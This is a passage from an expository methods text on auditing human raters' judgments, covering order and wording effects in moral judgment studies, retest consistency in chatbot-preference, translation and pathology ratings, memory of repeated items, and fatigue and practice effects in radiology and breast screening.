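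Only the first scenario each participant saw shows the effect of wording without the influence of an earlier answer. In that scenario, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky program when the options described deaths and 32% when they described people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. On the second scenario, participants' answers moved towards what they had chosen under the opposite wording, even though the disaster was different. As with the trolley cases, neither reflection nor familiarity with this kind of wording effect made a detectable difference.

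Some of this may come from people interpreting the wording reasonably. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's argument that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the safe option when the wording is about people saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. They reply that the wording should then have affected answers to the second scenario as much as answers to the first, but it affected them less. That counts against Mandel's reading as the whole explanation, though his reading could still be part of it.

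Ordinary material will probably produce smaller effects than this. The philosophers' result corresponds to a d of about 1.1. In a meta-analysis of 146 experiments on wording and moral judgment, McDonald (2021) found an average d of 0.50 in between-rater designs, and 0.22 after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

### From cases to principles

Carry-over can also affect whether people endorse a general principle. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Philosophers often use it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. At the end of the 2012 study, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several was better than, worse than or the same as doing so as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement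 of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first.

The gap widened when the order of another pair of cases, about moral luck, also favoured the same side. (In moral luck cases, two people behave identically but only one does harm. For example, one drunk driver hits a girl and another hits a tree.) 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs were ordered to encourage different ratings, compared with 28% when both were ordered to encourage equal ratings. Among those with PhDs and competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine didn't depend on the order of the trolley cases. Schwitzgebel suggests that the philosophers chose a principle to fit verdicts that the order had already influenced, and that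 their training made them better at seeing which principle would fit.

The 2015 study didn't reproduce this. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time after seeing Switch first and 62% of the time after seeing Push or Drop first. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points in one direction to 6 in the other, which excludes the earlier gap of 16. But the set-up had changed. The disaster scenarios came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, the moral luck cases were gone, and half the participants were told to reflect. The condition most like the original included only 66 philosophers who didn't know the earlier research, too few to settle whether these changes explain the different result. The order effect on verdicts about Switch has much better support than the effect on principles.

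### Did the studies test expertise?

Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the 2012 study gave philosophers and laypeople different tasks. A layperson meeting the trolley problem has to work out an answer, while a philosopher has taught it for years and could simply report the usual answer, which was fixed long before the experiment. If so, it is puzzling that order affected philosophers at all, and Rini considers four explanations.

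Some participants may not have been real experts, or may have read too quickly to recognise the cases. Others may never have formed an opinion, and gave one only because they had to answer. Rini notes that when a survey of professional philosophers allowed other answers, only 47.9% gave a plain verdict on the trolley case. None of these explanations would show that philosophers' considered judgments are unreliable. Finally, some philosophers' verdicts may really change from one occasion to the next. Rini thinks even this would be harmless if those philosophers know it and don't build theories on those verdicts.

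Schwitzgebel (2015) replied that most of the philosophers had come through emails forwarded by department chairs, and that a median of 40 seconds on the opening scenario is long enough for a thoughtful answer. The 2015 study had asked about familiarity and stable opinions in response to an early version of Rini's paper, and philosophers who claimed stable opinions showed order effects just as large. Rini answered in the comments that people dislike calling their own professional opinions unstable, so asking them about stability may not identify those whose opinions are stable. This weakens the 2015 reply, which depends on how philosophers describe themselves. Rini asked for studies that follow the same philosophers over time, and *How Stable are Moral Judgments* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) has since reported a longitudinal study of verdicts on dilemmas like these.

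A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that philosophers almost never judge several cases in quick succession without any context or guiding question. That limits how far the experiments' results apply to philosophy, but paid raters work through queues of unrelated items in this way, so the experimental conditions are close to normal for them.

### When an earlier case is evidence

Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, separate two kinds of order effect. In an updating effect, raters give each verdict before seeing the next case. Someone who judges Switch second already knows about Push, while someone who judges it first doesn't, so their verdicts may differ because they have different information. In a genuine ordering effect, raters have seen all the cases before giving a verdict, and the order still makes a difference.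 Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone is no reason to think a judgment unreliable.

Someone who reads Push first might notice that both acts kill a person who would otherwise have lived, and reasonably judge Switch more harshly. Someone who reads Switch first might have the same thought on reaching Push, too late to change the earlier rating. Schwitzgebel replies that specialists are unlikely to learn anything new about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire. This is persuasive for ethicists but wouldn't apply to an audit of ordinary raters, who may well learn from early items what a good answer looks like. Schwitzgebel also argues that the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect came after all the cases, so the order effect on it was genuine by Horne and Livengood's own definition, but that is the result that failed to replicate.

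An auditor can deal with this by having raters read all the cases before judging any. Any remaining difference between the groups then can't come from one group knowing more. This works for two short cases but is impractical for forty long ones. With that many, a few practice items that show the range of quality would at least give all raters a similar starting point.

### A later test with more kinds of wording

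In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five wording and presentation effects on moral philosophers and laypeople, in a preregistered study that showed different versions to different raters. In one scenario, a man on a pier can divert a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said whether he should do it, in response to a statement that mentioned either the five people saved or the fisherman killed. Across the five scenarios, the changes affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

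When the scenarios were analysed separately, only the saved-or-die disaster scenario had a clear effect on the philosophers, while laypeople were also affected by the shark scenario. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage for the philosophers. That seems too strong, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other without the two groups differing significantly, and they acknowledged to a reader that the shark result wouldn't survive a correction for testing several effects. Differences on later scenarios could also have carried over from earlier ones, because everyone saw the five scenarios in the same order and each participant's wordings all leaned the same way. Only the shark scenario avoids this problem, because it always came first.

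### How many raters would have changed their verdict?

A between-rater study measures how far a group's average moves. It can't identify which raters would have answered differently in the other order, and it leaves even their number wide open. Rini reads the 70% and 28% endorsement figures as showing that order affected only 42% of philosophers. This is right only if the order pushed nobody the other way. Here are two invented pools of 100 raters that would both produce those figures:

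| Rater would endorse the doctrine | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the order that favours it | 42 | 70 |
| Only in the opposite order | 0 | 28 |
| In both orders | 28 | 0 |
| In neither order | 30 | 2 |

In one pool 42 raters would change their verdict, and in the other 98 would. Pool 2 is far-fetched, but the group figures don't rule it out. If a share x of raters gives a particular answer in one order and a share y gives it in the other, the share who would change their answer is at least the difference between x and y, and at most the smaller of x + y and 2 − x − y. For the philosophers in the 2012 study whose same-rating figures were 54% and 73%, that share is between 19% and 73%.

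Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make the same complaint about research on wording. They argue that between-rater designs alone can't accurately estimate how widespread the effects are. Measuring that requires showing both versions to the same person, as a swap test does, even though remembering the first version may affect the second verdict.

A shift in the average can also occur without any rater being fickle. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog compares the saved-or-die effect to a visual illusion, because a person can feel sure that the safe option is right in one wording, that the risky option is right in the other, and that the two answers should match. Such a person would have a repeat flip rate of zero for each wording but would still flip whenever the wording changed.

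Order effects can cause problems even if they change only a minority of verdicts. Schwitzgebel points out that conclusions often rest on several judgments together. If each of five judgments has an independent 20% chance of being unstable, the chance that all five are stable is only 33%.

### What counterbalancing does to an average

To counterbalance, researchers give each order to half the raters and average over both. The effect of place, t, then adds t/2 to each case's average and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. This is why researchers who only want to compare two cases, or two chatbots, routinely counterbalance.

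Carry-over cancels in the same way only if it is equally strong in both directions. Otherwise, in the notation above, the counterbalanced difference between A and B is off by (c_B − c_A)/2. In the 2015 trolley ratings, for example, Push scored 5.5 and Switch 3.2 among participants who had seen no other case, a gap of 2.3 points. Averaged over both orders, the scores were 5.3 and 3.7, a gap of 1.6. (The Switch scores include people whose other case was Drop, so the comparison is approximate.) An auditor who wants to know how people judge a case on its own should use only each rater's first verdict, which is free of carry-over, though this discards half the data.

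Even when order effects cancel perfectly in the average, they remain in the individual verdicts. If a rater gave Switch a 4 after reading Push but would otherwise have given it a 3, a 3 from a rater in the other group doesn't correct that 4. This is acceptable for someone who needs only the averages, but a developer training a reward model uses the individual verdicts, often from only a few raters per item. Shuffling the items keeps the errors from all going in the same direction across the dataset, but the label on any particular item may still be wrong because of the item before it.

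## Showing the same item again after a delay

Auditors measure the repeat flip rate by showing the same item to the same rater on a later date, changing nothing else and hiding the earlier verdict. This rate is the baseline for every other audit.

Exact repeats are easy to run but harder to interpret, because raters may remember their earlier verdicts. A changed verdict may reflect a slip, something the rater has learned, or a new opinion.

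### A retest of preferences between chatbot responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied whether people like chatbots to use what they know about them. Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two responses to each, one written with access to notes about the participant and one without. They could call either response much better or slightly better, or say that the two were about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and agreement was 68%.

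| First verdict | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 24 verdicts may not all have been reversals, because a participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" also failed to prefer the same response again. The paper's table doesn't separate these cases, so participants reversed their preference at most 32% of the time.

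If the 75 comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 57% to 77%. But they came from only ten people, some of whom are probably more consistent than others. A correlation of just 0.1 between one person's results would widen the interval to roughly 53% to 80%. Even the wider interval rules out careless clicking, since someone who picked among the five options at random would prefer the same response again only 40% of the time. But the 68% is too imprecise to be a good baseline for an audit. If a rewording flipped 40% of verdicts, the excess over repetition alone could be anything from 17 points to slightly below zero, even with the narrower interval.

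The sample is also too small to show that strong preferences are steadier than slight ones. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 37. It would be surprising if strong preferences weren't steadier, but the researchers left the slight ones out of the reward model's data, citing their low consistency. This reduced the data from 673 preferences to 291, which is a large cut to base on 29 repeats.

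They also describe their reward model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%, as if consistency were the highest accuracy a model could reach. The limit may be higher, because a retest compares two noisy verdicts, while an accuracy test compares a prediction with only one. If raters choose their favourite with probability 0.846 on every pair, two verdicts agree 0.846² + 0.154², or 73.9%, of the time, but a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 84.6% of the time. If raters are instead certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 73.9%. The retest therefore puts the limit between 74% and 85%, before allowing for the small sample.

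### Correcting agreement for chance

Many researchers report repeats as Cohen's kappa instead of a flip rate. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items that got the same verdict both times, and p_e is the share that would match by chance if the two rounds were unrelated but each kept its own mix of verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to what chance would produce.

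Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1 to help doctors decide who should get immunotherapy. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports 4,441 cases in which a pathologist scored the same sample on day 1 and day 2 of a training programme. When a sample counted as positive if at least 1% of cells carried the protein, 95.9% of the verdicts matched. The pathologists called 19.3% of samples negative on day 1 and 20.1% on day 2, so chance agreement was 0.193 × 0.201 + 0.807 × 0.799, or about 0.684. Kappa was therefore (0.959 − 0.684)/(1 − 0.684), or 0.87.

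| Cutoff | Verdicts that changed | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cells | 4.1% | 68% | 0.87 |
| 50% of cells | 8.6% | 51% | 0.83 |

The flip rate at the 50% cutoff was more than double the rate at 1%, yet the kappas were nearly the same. About 80% of samples were positive at the 1% cutoff, so verdicts could easily match by chance, and kappa corrects for chance agreement.

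Rearranging the formula gives a flip rate of (1 − κ)(1 − p_e), so calculating it requires p_e as well as kappa. In a forced choice between two responses in random positions, p_e is about 0.5, so a kappa of 0.6 means that about 20% of verdicts flipped. Auditors need raw flip rates to calculate excess flips, and should report them even alongside kappa.

### Agreement within and between translation raters

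WMT, an annual comparison of machine translation systems, has long repeated items for its human annotators. *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2016) lists the average kappas from 2012 to 2015, when annotators ranked competing translations. Annotators' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.407 in 2012 to 0.595 in 2015, and agreement between different annotators ranged from 0.260 in 2013 to 0.405 in 2015. If chance agreement was 50%, annotators changed 20% to 30% of their own verdicts, and if chance agreement was lower, they changed more.

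Comparing agreement within and between raters shows whether raters have lasting differences of taste. Suppose rater i prefers response A with probability p_i. On a repeat, this rater's two verdicts differ 2p_i(1 − p_i) of the time. Two raters drawn at random from a large pool differ 2p̄(1 − p̄) of the time, where p̄ is the pool's average probability. Averaging over the pool and subtracting gives:

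disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = 2 × variance of p_i

If everyone has the same probability p of giving a particular one of two verdicts, two people disagree as often as one person disagrees with their own earlier verdict. If half the pool has p = 0.9 and half has p = 0.5, raters disagree with themselves 34% of the time and with each other 42% of the time. The gap in the WMT kappas therefore suggests that annotators differed in more than random error. But annotators who remembered their earlier rankings would also have agreed with themselves more than with others.

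### Repeats and damaged items as a screen for workers

Repeating items can't reveal a worker who gives every translation the same score, so when Graham and colleagues collected scores out of 100 from crowd workers, they hid deliberately damaged copies of some translations in the tasks alongside the originals. They discarded all ratings from workers who couldn't reliably tell the copies from the originals. They kept 59,400 of the 106,000 ratings they list, and the share kept ranged from 32% for one language pair to 76% for another.

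Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe how WMT makes the damaged items. The organisers replace a run of words with an equally long run from another translation. The inserted words are usually fluent on their own, so a worker has to read the whole sentence to be sure something is wrong. Some WMT tasks also include exact repeats, which should get similar scores, and human translations, which should score higher than machine ones.

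Most annotators gave the damaged sentences scores close to zero. Passing this test shows that an annotator is reading, but it is little evidence that they can tell a good translation from a slightly better one. Repeats test whether an annotator scores the same item consistently. Knowles and Lo point out that WMT's reports have sometimes treated quality control as if it measured agreement.

When raters score the same item twice, the typical size of the change, ignoring its direction, is more informative than the average difference. An average of zero shows that scores didn't drift up or down overall, but a rise of 40 points on one sentence and a fall of 40 on another would also average out to zero. In the repeats from 2018 to 2020 that Knowles and Lo examined, the average difference wasn't significantly different from zero and the most common difference was zero, but some scores changed by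 the full 100 points. In a smaller set from 2022, most annotators had a median change of 5 points or less, but some had medians as high as 29. These medians are rough because each is based on only five to seven repeated sentences.

Small changes between an annotator's first and repeat scores can also come from using a narrow range of scores. One annotator scored all 100 sentences in a set between 83 and 87, so the score for a repeated sentence could not change by more than 4 points.

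### The same sentence beside damaged ones

WMT's quality checks also created an accidental experiment on context. In the 2022 evaluation, annotators scored sentences one at a time but could see the rest of the document. The organisers damaged certain sentences in some repeated documents, so annotators scored the unchanged sentences in two different contexts. Knowles and Lo compared each annotator's scores for these unchanged sentences across the two versions.

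| Position of the unchanged sentence | Pairs of scores | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Before any damaged sentence | 2,378 | −0.26 points |
| After at least one damaged sentence | 8,924 | 1.9 points |

Scores fell slightly after annotators had seen a damaged sentence, but the median sentence's score didn't change in either group. The drop appeared in the 2019 and 2020 data, but not in the 2021 data or the English–Japanese scores.

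For a translated document, the drop may be reasonable, because a sentence that follows nonsense no longer belongs to a coherent text. That reason doesn't apply to a queue of unrelated chatbot responses. An auditor who puts control edits and exact repeats in the same queue should therefore keep them apart. Otherwise, the damaged items may lower the scores of the repeats that follow them and raise the baseline.

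### What raters remember

Memory can distort the exact repeat more than any other audit because an unchanged item is the easiest to recognise. If raters remember their verdict on a share m of items and give it again, the observed flip rate is (1 − m) times what it would otherwise be. For example, if m is 20%, a true flip rate of 40% would appear as 32%.

Memory of earlier verdicts can make a harmless presentation change look harmful. Suppose raters who remembered nothing would flip their verdicts 40% of the time on both exact repeats and reworded items. If they repeat a remembered verdict on 30% of the exact repeats but only 10% of the reworded items, which are harder to recognise, they will flip on 28% of the exact repeats and 36% of the reworded items. The audit will then show 8 points of excess flips even though the rewording changed nobody's judgment.

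Most evidence on how well raters remember items they have judged comes from medical imaging. *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* (2013) reports that readers distinguished repeated radiographs from new ones with 60.7% accuracy. Warning them about the memory test beforehand made no significant difference.

In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists each interpreted ten chest radiographs. After at least a day, they saw 12 more, half of them from patients in the first set. They said they remembered 50% of the returning patients, but also 20.2% of the new ones. If they guessed just as often about returning patients they didn't recognise, they truly recognised about 37% of the returning patients. The second set showed those patients in follow-up images instead of the originals, so recognition of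 identical images could well be higher.

Raters are less likely to recognize a repeated item after a longer gap. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018) describes an experiment in which four radiologists looked through a set of mammograms that included seven each of them had interpreted two to three years earlier. Only one radiologist correctly identified any of their own cases, and identified only one. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reports that a gap of 50 days was enough to eliminate conscious memory of radiological images in one study, while after gaps of minutes to days readers still did slightly better than chance at recognizing images.

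Researchers often wait less time than that. Haygood, Smith and Sun reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have biased the results. Of the 52 that reported whether they left a gap, six left none. The median gap was 14 days, the most common was 7, and the longest was 730.

### Does recognition change the verdict?

A rater can recognise an item without remembering the verdict. *Consistency of response and image recognition pulmonary nodules* (2014) tested whether recognition makes readings more consistent. Thirteen radiologists looked for lung nodules on 40 radiographs, then a few days later on a second set of 40, half of which were repeats. They also said whether they had seen each image before. In five of six analyses, readings weren't significantly more consistent for recognised images. The sixth, which left out the least certain answers about recognition, found a slight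 difference in the expected direction (p = 0.04), but one such result in six is weak evidence. When Haygood, Ryan and colleagues asked radiologists about the position of a catheter in *Image recognition and consistency of response*, answers tended to be slightly more consistent for images the radiologists didn't recognise.

These results are reassuring, but they compare images that happened to be memorable with images that weren't. A radiograph with several striking abnormalities is easier to recognise and may also be harder to read the same way twice, which could hide an effect of memory. The comparison would also miss any influence of memory that readers weren't aware of.

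Haygood and Evans report a case where memory may have influenced readers without their knowing it. Maria Kallergi had two readers assess thyroid cancer patients from whole-body scans, then again with extra high-resolution scans of the head and neck. The readers did the second round within two days and insisted that they hadn't remembered the cases. Kallergi asked them to repeat the second round a month later. The readings made within two days resembled the original ones, but those made a month later differed significantly from both. Memory seems to have concealed the effect of the extra scans. But there were only two readers, and they were on their third round by then, so chance or practice could also have contributed.

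### From radiographs to text

Text is probably easier to recognise than a chest radiograph. Most radiographs look alike to anyone who reads them all day. Haygood describes accidentally interpreting the same unremarkable image twice in a row, but recognising another after four years because it showed an unusual tumour. Haygood and Evans cite experiments in which people recognised 85% of scenes drawn from four categories, such as forests and beaches, but only 67% when all the scenes came from one category. A queue of questions about tax, grief and football is more like the scenes from four categories. People also remember material better the longer they look at it, and a rater may spend several minutes on two long responses.

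Expertise probably adds to this. *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs* reports that radiologists remembered radiographs better than novices did but had no advantage with everyday scenes. Evans (2015) suggests that radiologists may learn the patterns that indicate a disease without necessarily remembering particular images. But someone judging an argument about rent control has to follow that particular argument, and an economist may remember exactly where it went wrong.

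The finding that recognition doesn't affect consistency is also harder to apply to preferences. A radiologist who recognises an image can look for the nodule again, and what is in the image limits how far memory can change the answer. A rater choosing between two equally good responses has much less evidence to decide with, so remembering the old choice could easily determine the new one. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* rejudged responses to questions from their own lives after only three days. Memory may well have helped them repeat their verdicts, which would then have changed more often after a longer gap.

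### Slips, learning and changes of mind

An auditor can use the repeat flip rate as a baseline without knowing why verdicts changed, because the same causes operate in any other audit with the same gap. But the reasons matter to anyone deciding how to use the verdicts. If a rater's verdicts vary at random, averaging several of them helps. If the rater has learned something, the later verdict is probably better. If the rater has changed their mind, each verdict may accurately record what they thought at the time.

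Random inconsistency should be most common in close cases, since the chance of a flip, 2p(1 − p), is highest when p is 0.5. Medical readings show this pattern. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, months apart, with 92% agreement for invasive cancer, 84% for cancer confined to the milk ducts, and 53% for benign tissue with abnormal cells, a diagnosis between normal tissue and cancer. Changes on graded scales also tend to be small. *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* reports that when one radiologist scored 1,208 images twice, 30% of the scores changed by one class and fewer than 1% changed by more. Counting a one-class change as a complete reversal would make this radiologist look much less reliable than they were.

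Showing an item a third time can separate random inconsistency from a lasting change. Suppose a rater chooses A over B with a constant probability of 0.9. This rater is as likely to answer A and then B as B and then A, and will probably answer A the third time in either case. Across all items whose verdict changed between the first two showings, the third verdict will therefore match the first verdict half the time and the second verdict half the time, whatever that probability is. If raters have changed their minds for good, the third verdict will nearly always match the second. The third showing needs a gap at least as long as the one before the second, or raters will repeat their second verdict from memory and appear to have changed their minds for good.

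Learning also lasts, but it tends to move many raters in the same direction. Random flips with a constant p should go both ways equally often. In the PD-L1 study, 107 verdicts at the 1% cutoff changed from positive to negative and 73 changed from negative to positive. If each flip were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The imbalance could reflect training, but the study used only 15 samples, so a few borderline ones could also explain it.

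A cleaner test uses fresh items, which the auditor assigns at random to the early or late session and shows only once. If verdicts on the late items are systematically stricter, the raters have changed how they judge in general, and memory of particular items can't be the reason. The change could come from learning or another effect of practice. A change of mind about one argument wouldn't affect verdicts on unrelated items.

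Varying the delay gives limited information about why verdicts change. If verdicts flip 20% of the time after a week and 30% after a month, the increase may be because raters had longer to reconsider or because they forgot more of their old answers. Asking raters which items they recognise helps distinguish these explanations, although it won't detect memories they aren't aware of.

### Choosing the interval, spacing and disguise

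Two weeks is a reasonable minimum gap for an exact repeat, and a month is better for distinctive text. Guidelines from the College of American Pathologists recommend about two weeks, and Haygood and Evans note that most forgetting happens in the first month. A longer gap can be worse, because raters have more time to change their minds and some won't come back. *Validation of digital microscopy* also notes that a longer gap lengthens the study. If both showings must happen in one session, the repeat flip rate is best treated as a lower limit.

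Repeats should make up a small share of the later session, scattered among new items and in a different order from before. Haygood and Evans explain that recognising one item can prompt a person to recognise the next if the two originally appeared together. People also remember the beginning and end of a series best, so the auditor should take repeats from the middle of the first session. Surrounding a repeat with items on the same topic makes it less distinctive but could introduce carry-over, so both sessions should have a similar mix of topics and quality.

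Repeated text is harder to disguise than a repeated image. In *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, pathologists saw the same tissue at a different angle in each of three sessions, which made it less familiar without altering it. Rewriting a sentence for the same purpose would test rewording instead of exact repetition. It is safer to leave the text unchanged and hide that it is a repeat by removing old verdicts, item numbers and dates from the screen. Choosing only forgettable items would also reduce recognition, but the resulting flip rate might not apply to more memorable ones.

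The auditor can check how well this has worked by asking raters which items they had seen before, but only after the last verdict, since asking earlier would alert them to the repeats. The question should cover new items as well as repeats, because the radiologists in Fink and colleagues' study claimed to remember a fifth of the patients they had never seen. The auditor can also use separate people for the memory test. In *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement*, 24 doctors who hadn't taken part in the main experiment received 12 radiographs and, two months later, the same 12 mixed with 12 new ones. If an auditor does this with text and people can't tell old items from new, the gap is probably long enough for the main raters as well, provided that both groups spend a similar amount of time on each item.

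## Judging again in a different state

A rater may judge the same item differently when their own state has changed. For example, a rater might compare two answers about a mortgage at nine in the morning, then see them again two weeks later at the end of a long shift and pick the other one. The change could be due to tiredness or to the time that passed. To measure the effect of the rater's state, the auditor has to assign it at random, such as by tossing a coin to decide whether a rater judges an item early or late in a session, with or without a time limit, or before or after practice.

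### Crossing state with time

If every rater judges the items first rested and then tired, the auditor can't tell whether tiredness or elapsed time changed the verdicts. To separate the two, the auditor can have some raters judge rested first and tired second, others tired first and rested second, and a third group rested both times. All the groups wait equally long between showings.

Suppose raters score answers out of 100. Let s be the amount that tiredness adds to a score, and t the amount that a second showing adds in any state. A tired first judgment may also affect the second one, for instance because the rater skimmed the answer and kept a wrong impression of it. Call that carry-over c. The average change from the first showing to the second is then:

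| Group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Rested, then tired | t + s |
| Tired, then rested | t − s + c |
| Rested both times | t |
| Tired both times | t + c |

If the auditor has only the two crossed groups, half the difference between their changes gives s − c/2 instead of s, because carry-over distorts the result, as it can with counterbalanced cases. The biostatistician Reed lists carry-over as the most serious criticism of this two-group design. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, point out that the design never includes anyone who stays in the same condition. One of their remedies is to randomly assign each person's condition again at the second session, which produces all four groups in the table. Adding the rested-only group is enough here, because subtracting its change from the rested-to-tired group's change gives exactly s.

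The group that is tired both times is useful when tiredness makes verdicts more erratic without pushing them in any direction. Suppose a rater picks the better response with probability 0.9 when rested and 0.7 when tired. The rater's verdicts flip 18% of the time when rested twice, 42% when tired twice, and 34% when rested once and tired once. The flip rate between states is therefore 16 points higher than the rested baseline and 8 points lower than the tired one. The gap between 18% and 42% describes this rater much better than either of those differences, and the auditor can't measure it without the fourth group.

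Ho and Min advise against using repeated judgments to estimate an average effect, even with fresh randomisation, because the assumptions about carry-over are hard to check. An auditor who only wants to know whether tired raters are stricter can use first verdicts alone, but counting flips requires a second verdict.

### A million mammograms in two orders

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and say whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Both readers normally work through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades while they are reading the same women's mammograms. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the two readers would catch more cancers if they started from opposite ends of the batch.

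The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 37,688 batches and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, or either one forwards and the other backwards. Because both readers went backwards in some batches, a reader working in reverse could not tell which arm of the trial the batch was in.

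| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The researchers had planned for a benefit of one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. This lies just above the interval for detection, so the result narrowly rules it out. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but detection was also 0.88% against 0.87% at the 16 centres that prevented this. Readers departed from the assigned procedure for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which would have slightly diluted any real effect.

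A reader's verdicts do depend on when in the batch they come. The outcomes in the table are for a pair of readers, plus whoever settled their disagreements. When Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked at the first reader alone, the recall rate fell by more than a quarter, from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth, while that reader's cancer detection hardly changed.

A short calculation shows how the pair can conceal this. Suppose each reader independently recalls a woman with probability h if she comes early and l if she comes late. If the readers use the same order, she is early for both or late for both, and they disagree with average probability h(1 − h) + l(1 − l). If they use opposite orders, the probability is h(1 − l) + l(1 − h). The difference is:

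(h(1 − l) + l(1 − h)) − (h(1 − h) + l(1 − l)) = (h − l)²

With h at 6.4% and l at 4.6%, disagreement rises by only 0.03 percentage points for women at the two ends of a batch, and the order makes almost no difference for women in the middle. The trial's interval for disagreement is 0.13 points wide, so even a million women were too few to show the effect reliably.

The calculation treats all women as equally likely to be recalled. If the whole shift fell on the same borderline tenth of women for both readers, disagreement would rise about ten times as much, and the trial would probably have detected it. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers have different thresholds and notice different abnormalities, so the extra recalls early in a batch may fall on different women for each reader, and reversing the order would then barely affect disagreement. An auditor interested in a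 rater's state should therefore analyse that rater's own verdicts.

### Late in the session, or tired?

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to follow readers through as many as 200 women after a break of at least 20 minutes. Recall fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly, which suggests that fading attention was not the reason recall fell. The reversed batches help to rule out the possibility that the women at the end of a batch were healthier, because the reader who worked backwards saw those women first and recall still fell as that reader went on.

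The researchers favour the explanation that readers search for less time and demand stronger evidence before recalling anyone, but don't lose their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. This looks more like settling into the task than exhaustion. The researchers also discuss an observational study in Norway, in which cancer detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%. A stricter threshold could explain both countries' results if it makes readers miss more cancers in one programme than in the other, but the populations and screening intervals also differ.

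Laboratory studies have found clearer harm. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in the same 60 bone examinations before and after a day's work. Their accuracy, measured as the chance of rating a random fracture case above a random normal one, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe a study of 12 radiologists in which the same measure was 0.926 during an ordinary day and 0.806 after a night shift.

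*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six experiments and found that position within a session had mixed effects. The share of abnormal cases that readers caught fell by 41 percentage points over the course of 100 chest scans but rose by 15 points over the course of 27 mammograms. The chest scan task was the only one in which the experimenters limited the time per case, by fixing the speed at which readers scrolled.

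The laboratory experiments also had a far higher proportion of abnormal cases (41% to 76%) than the screening trial (under 1%). Readers in the trial set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. Chatbot raters usually set their own pace too, but nobody's health depends on their attention, so neither setting closely matches theirs.

The fracture study comes nearest to the right design for an audit because the same people judged the same images in two states. But it had no group that was rested both times, so it can't show how many individual verdicts changed because of the workday.

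### Practice only goes one way

Raters can't undo practice the way they can recover from fatigue, so an audit of practice needs two groups. Both groups judge the same items twice. Between the two rounds, one group judges other items while the other waits. Any difference between the groups in how their verdicts change is due to practice.

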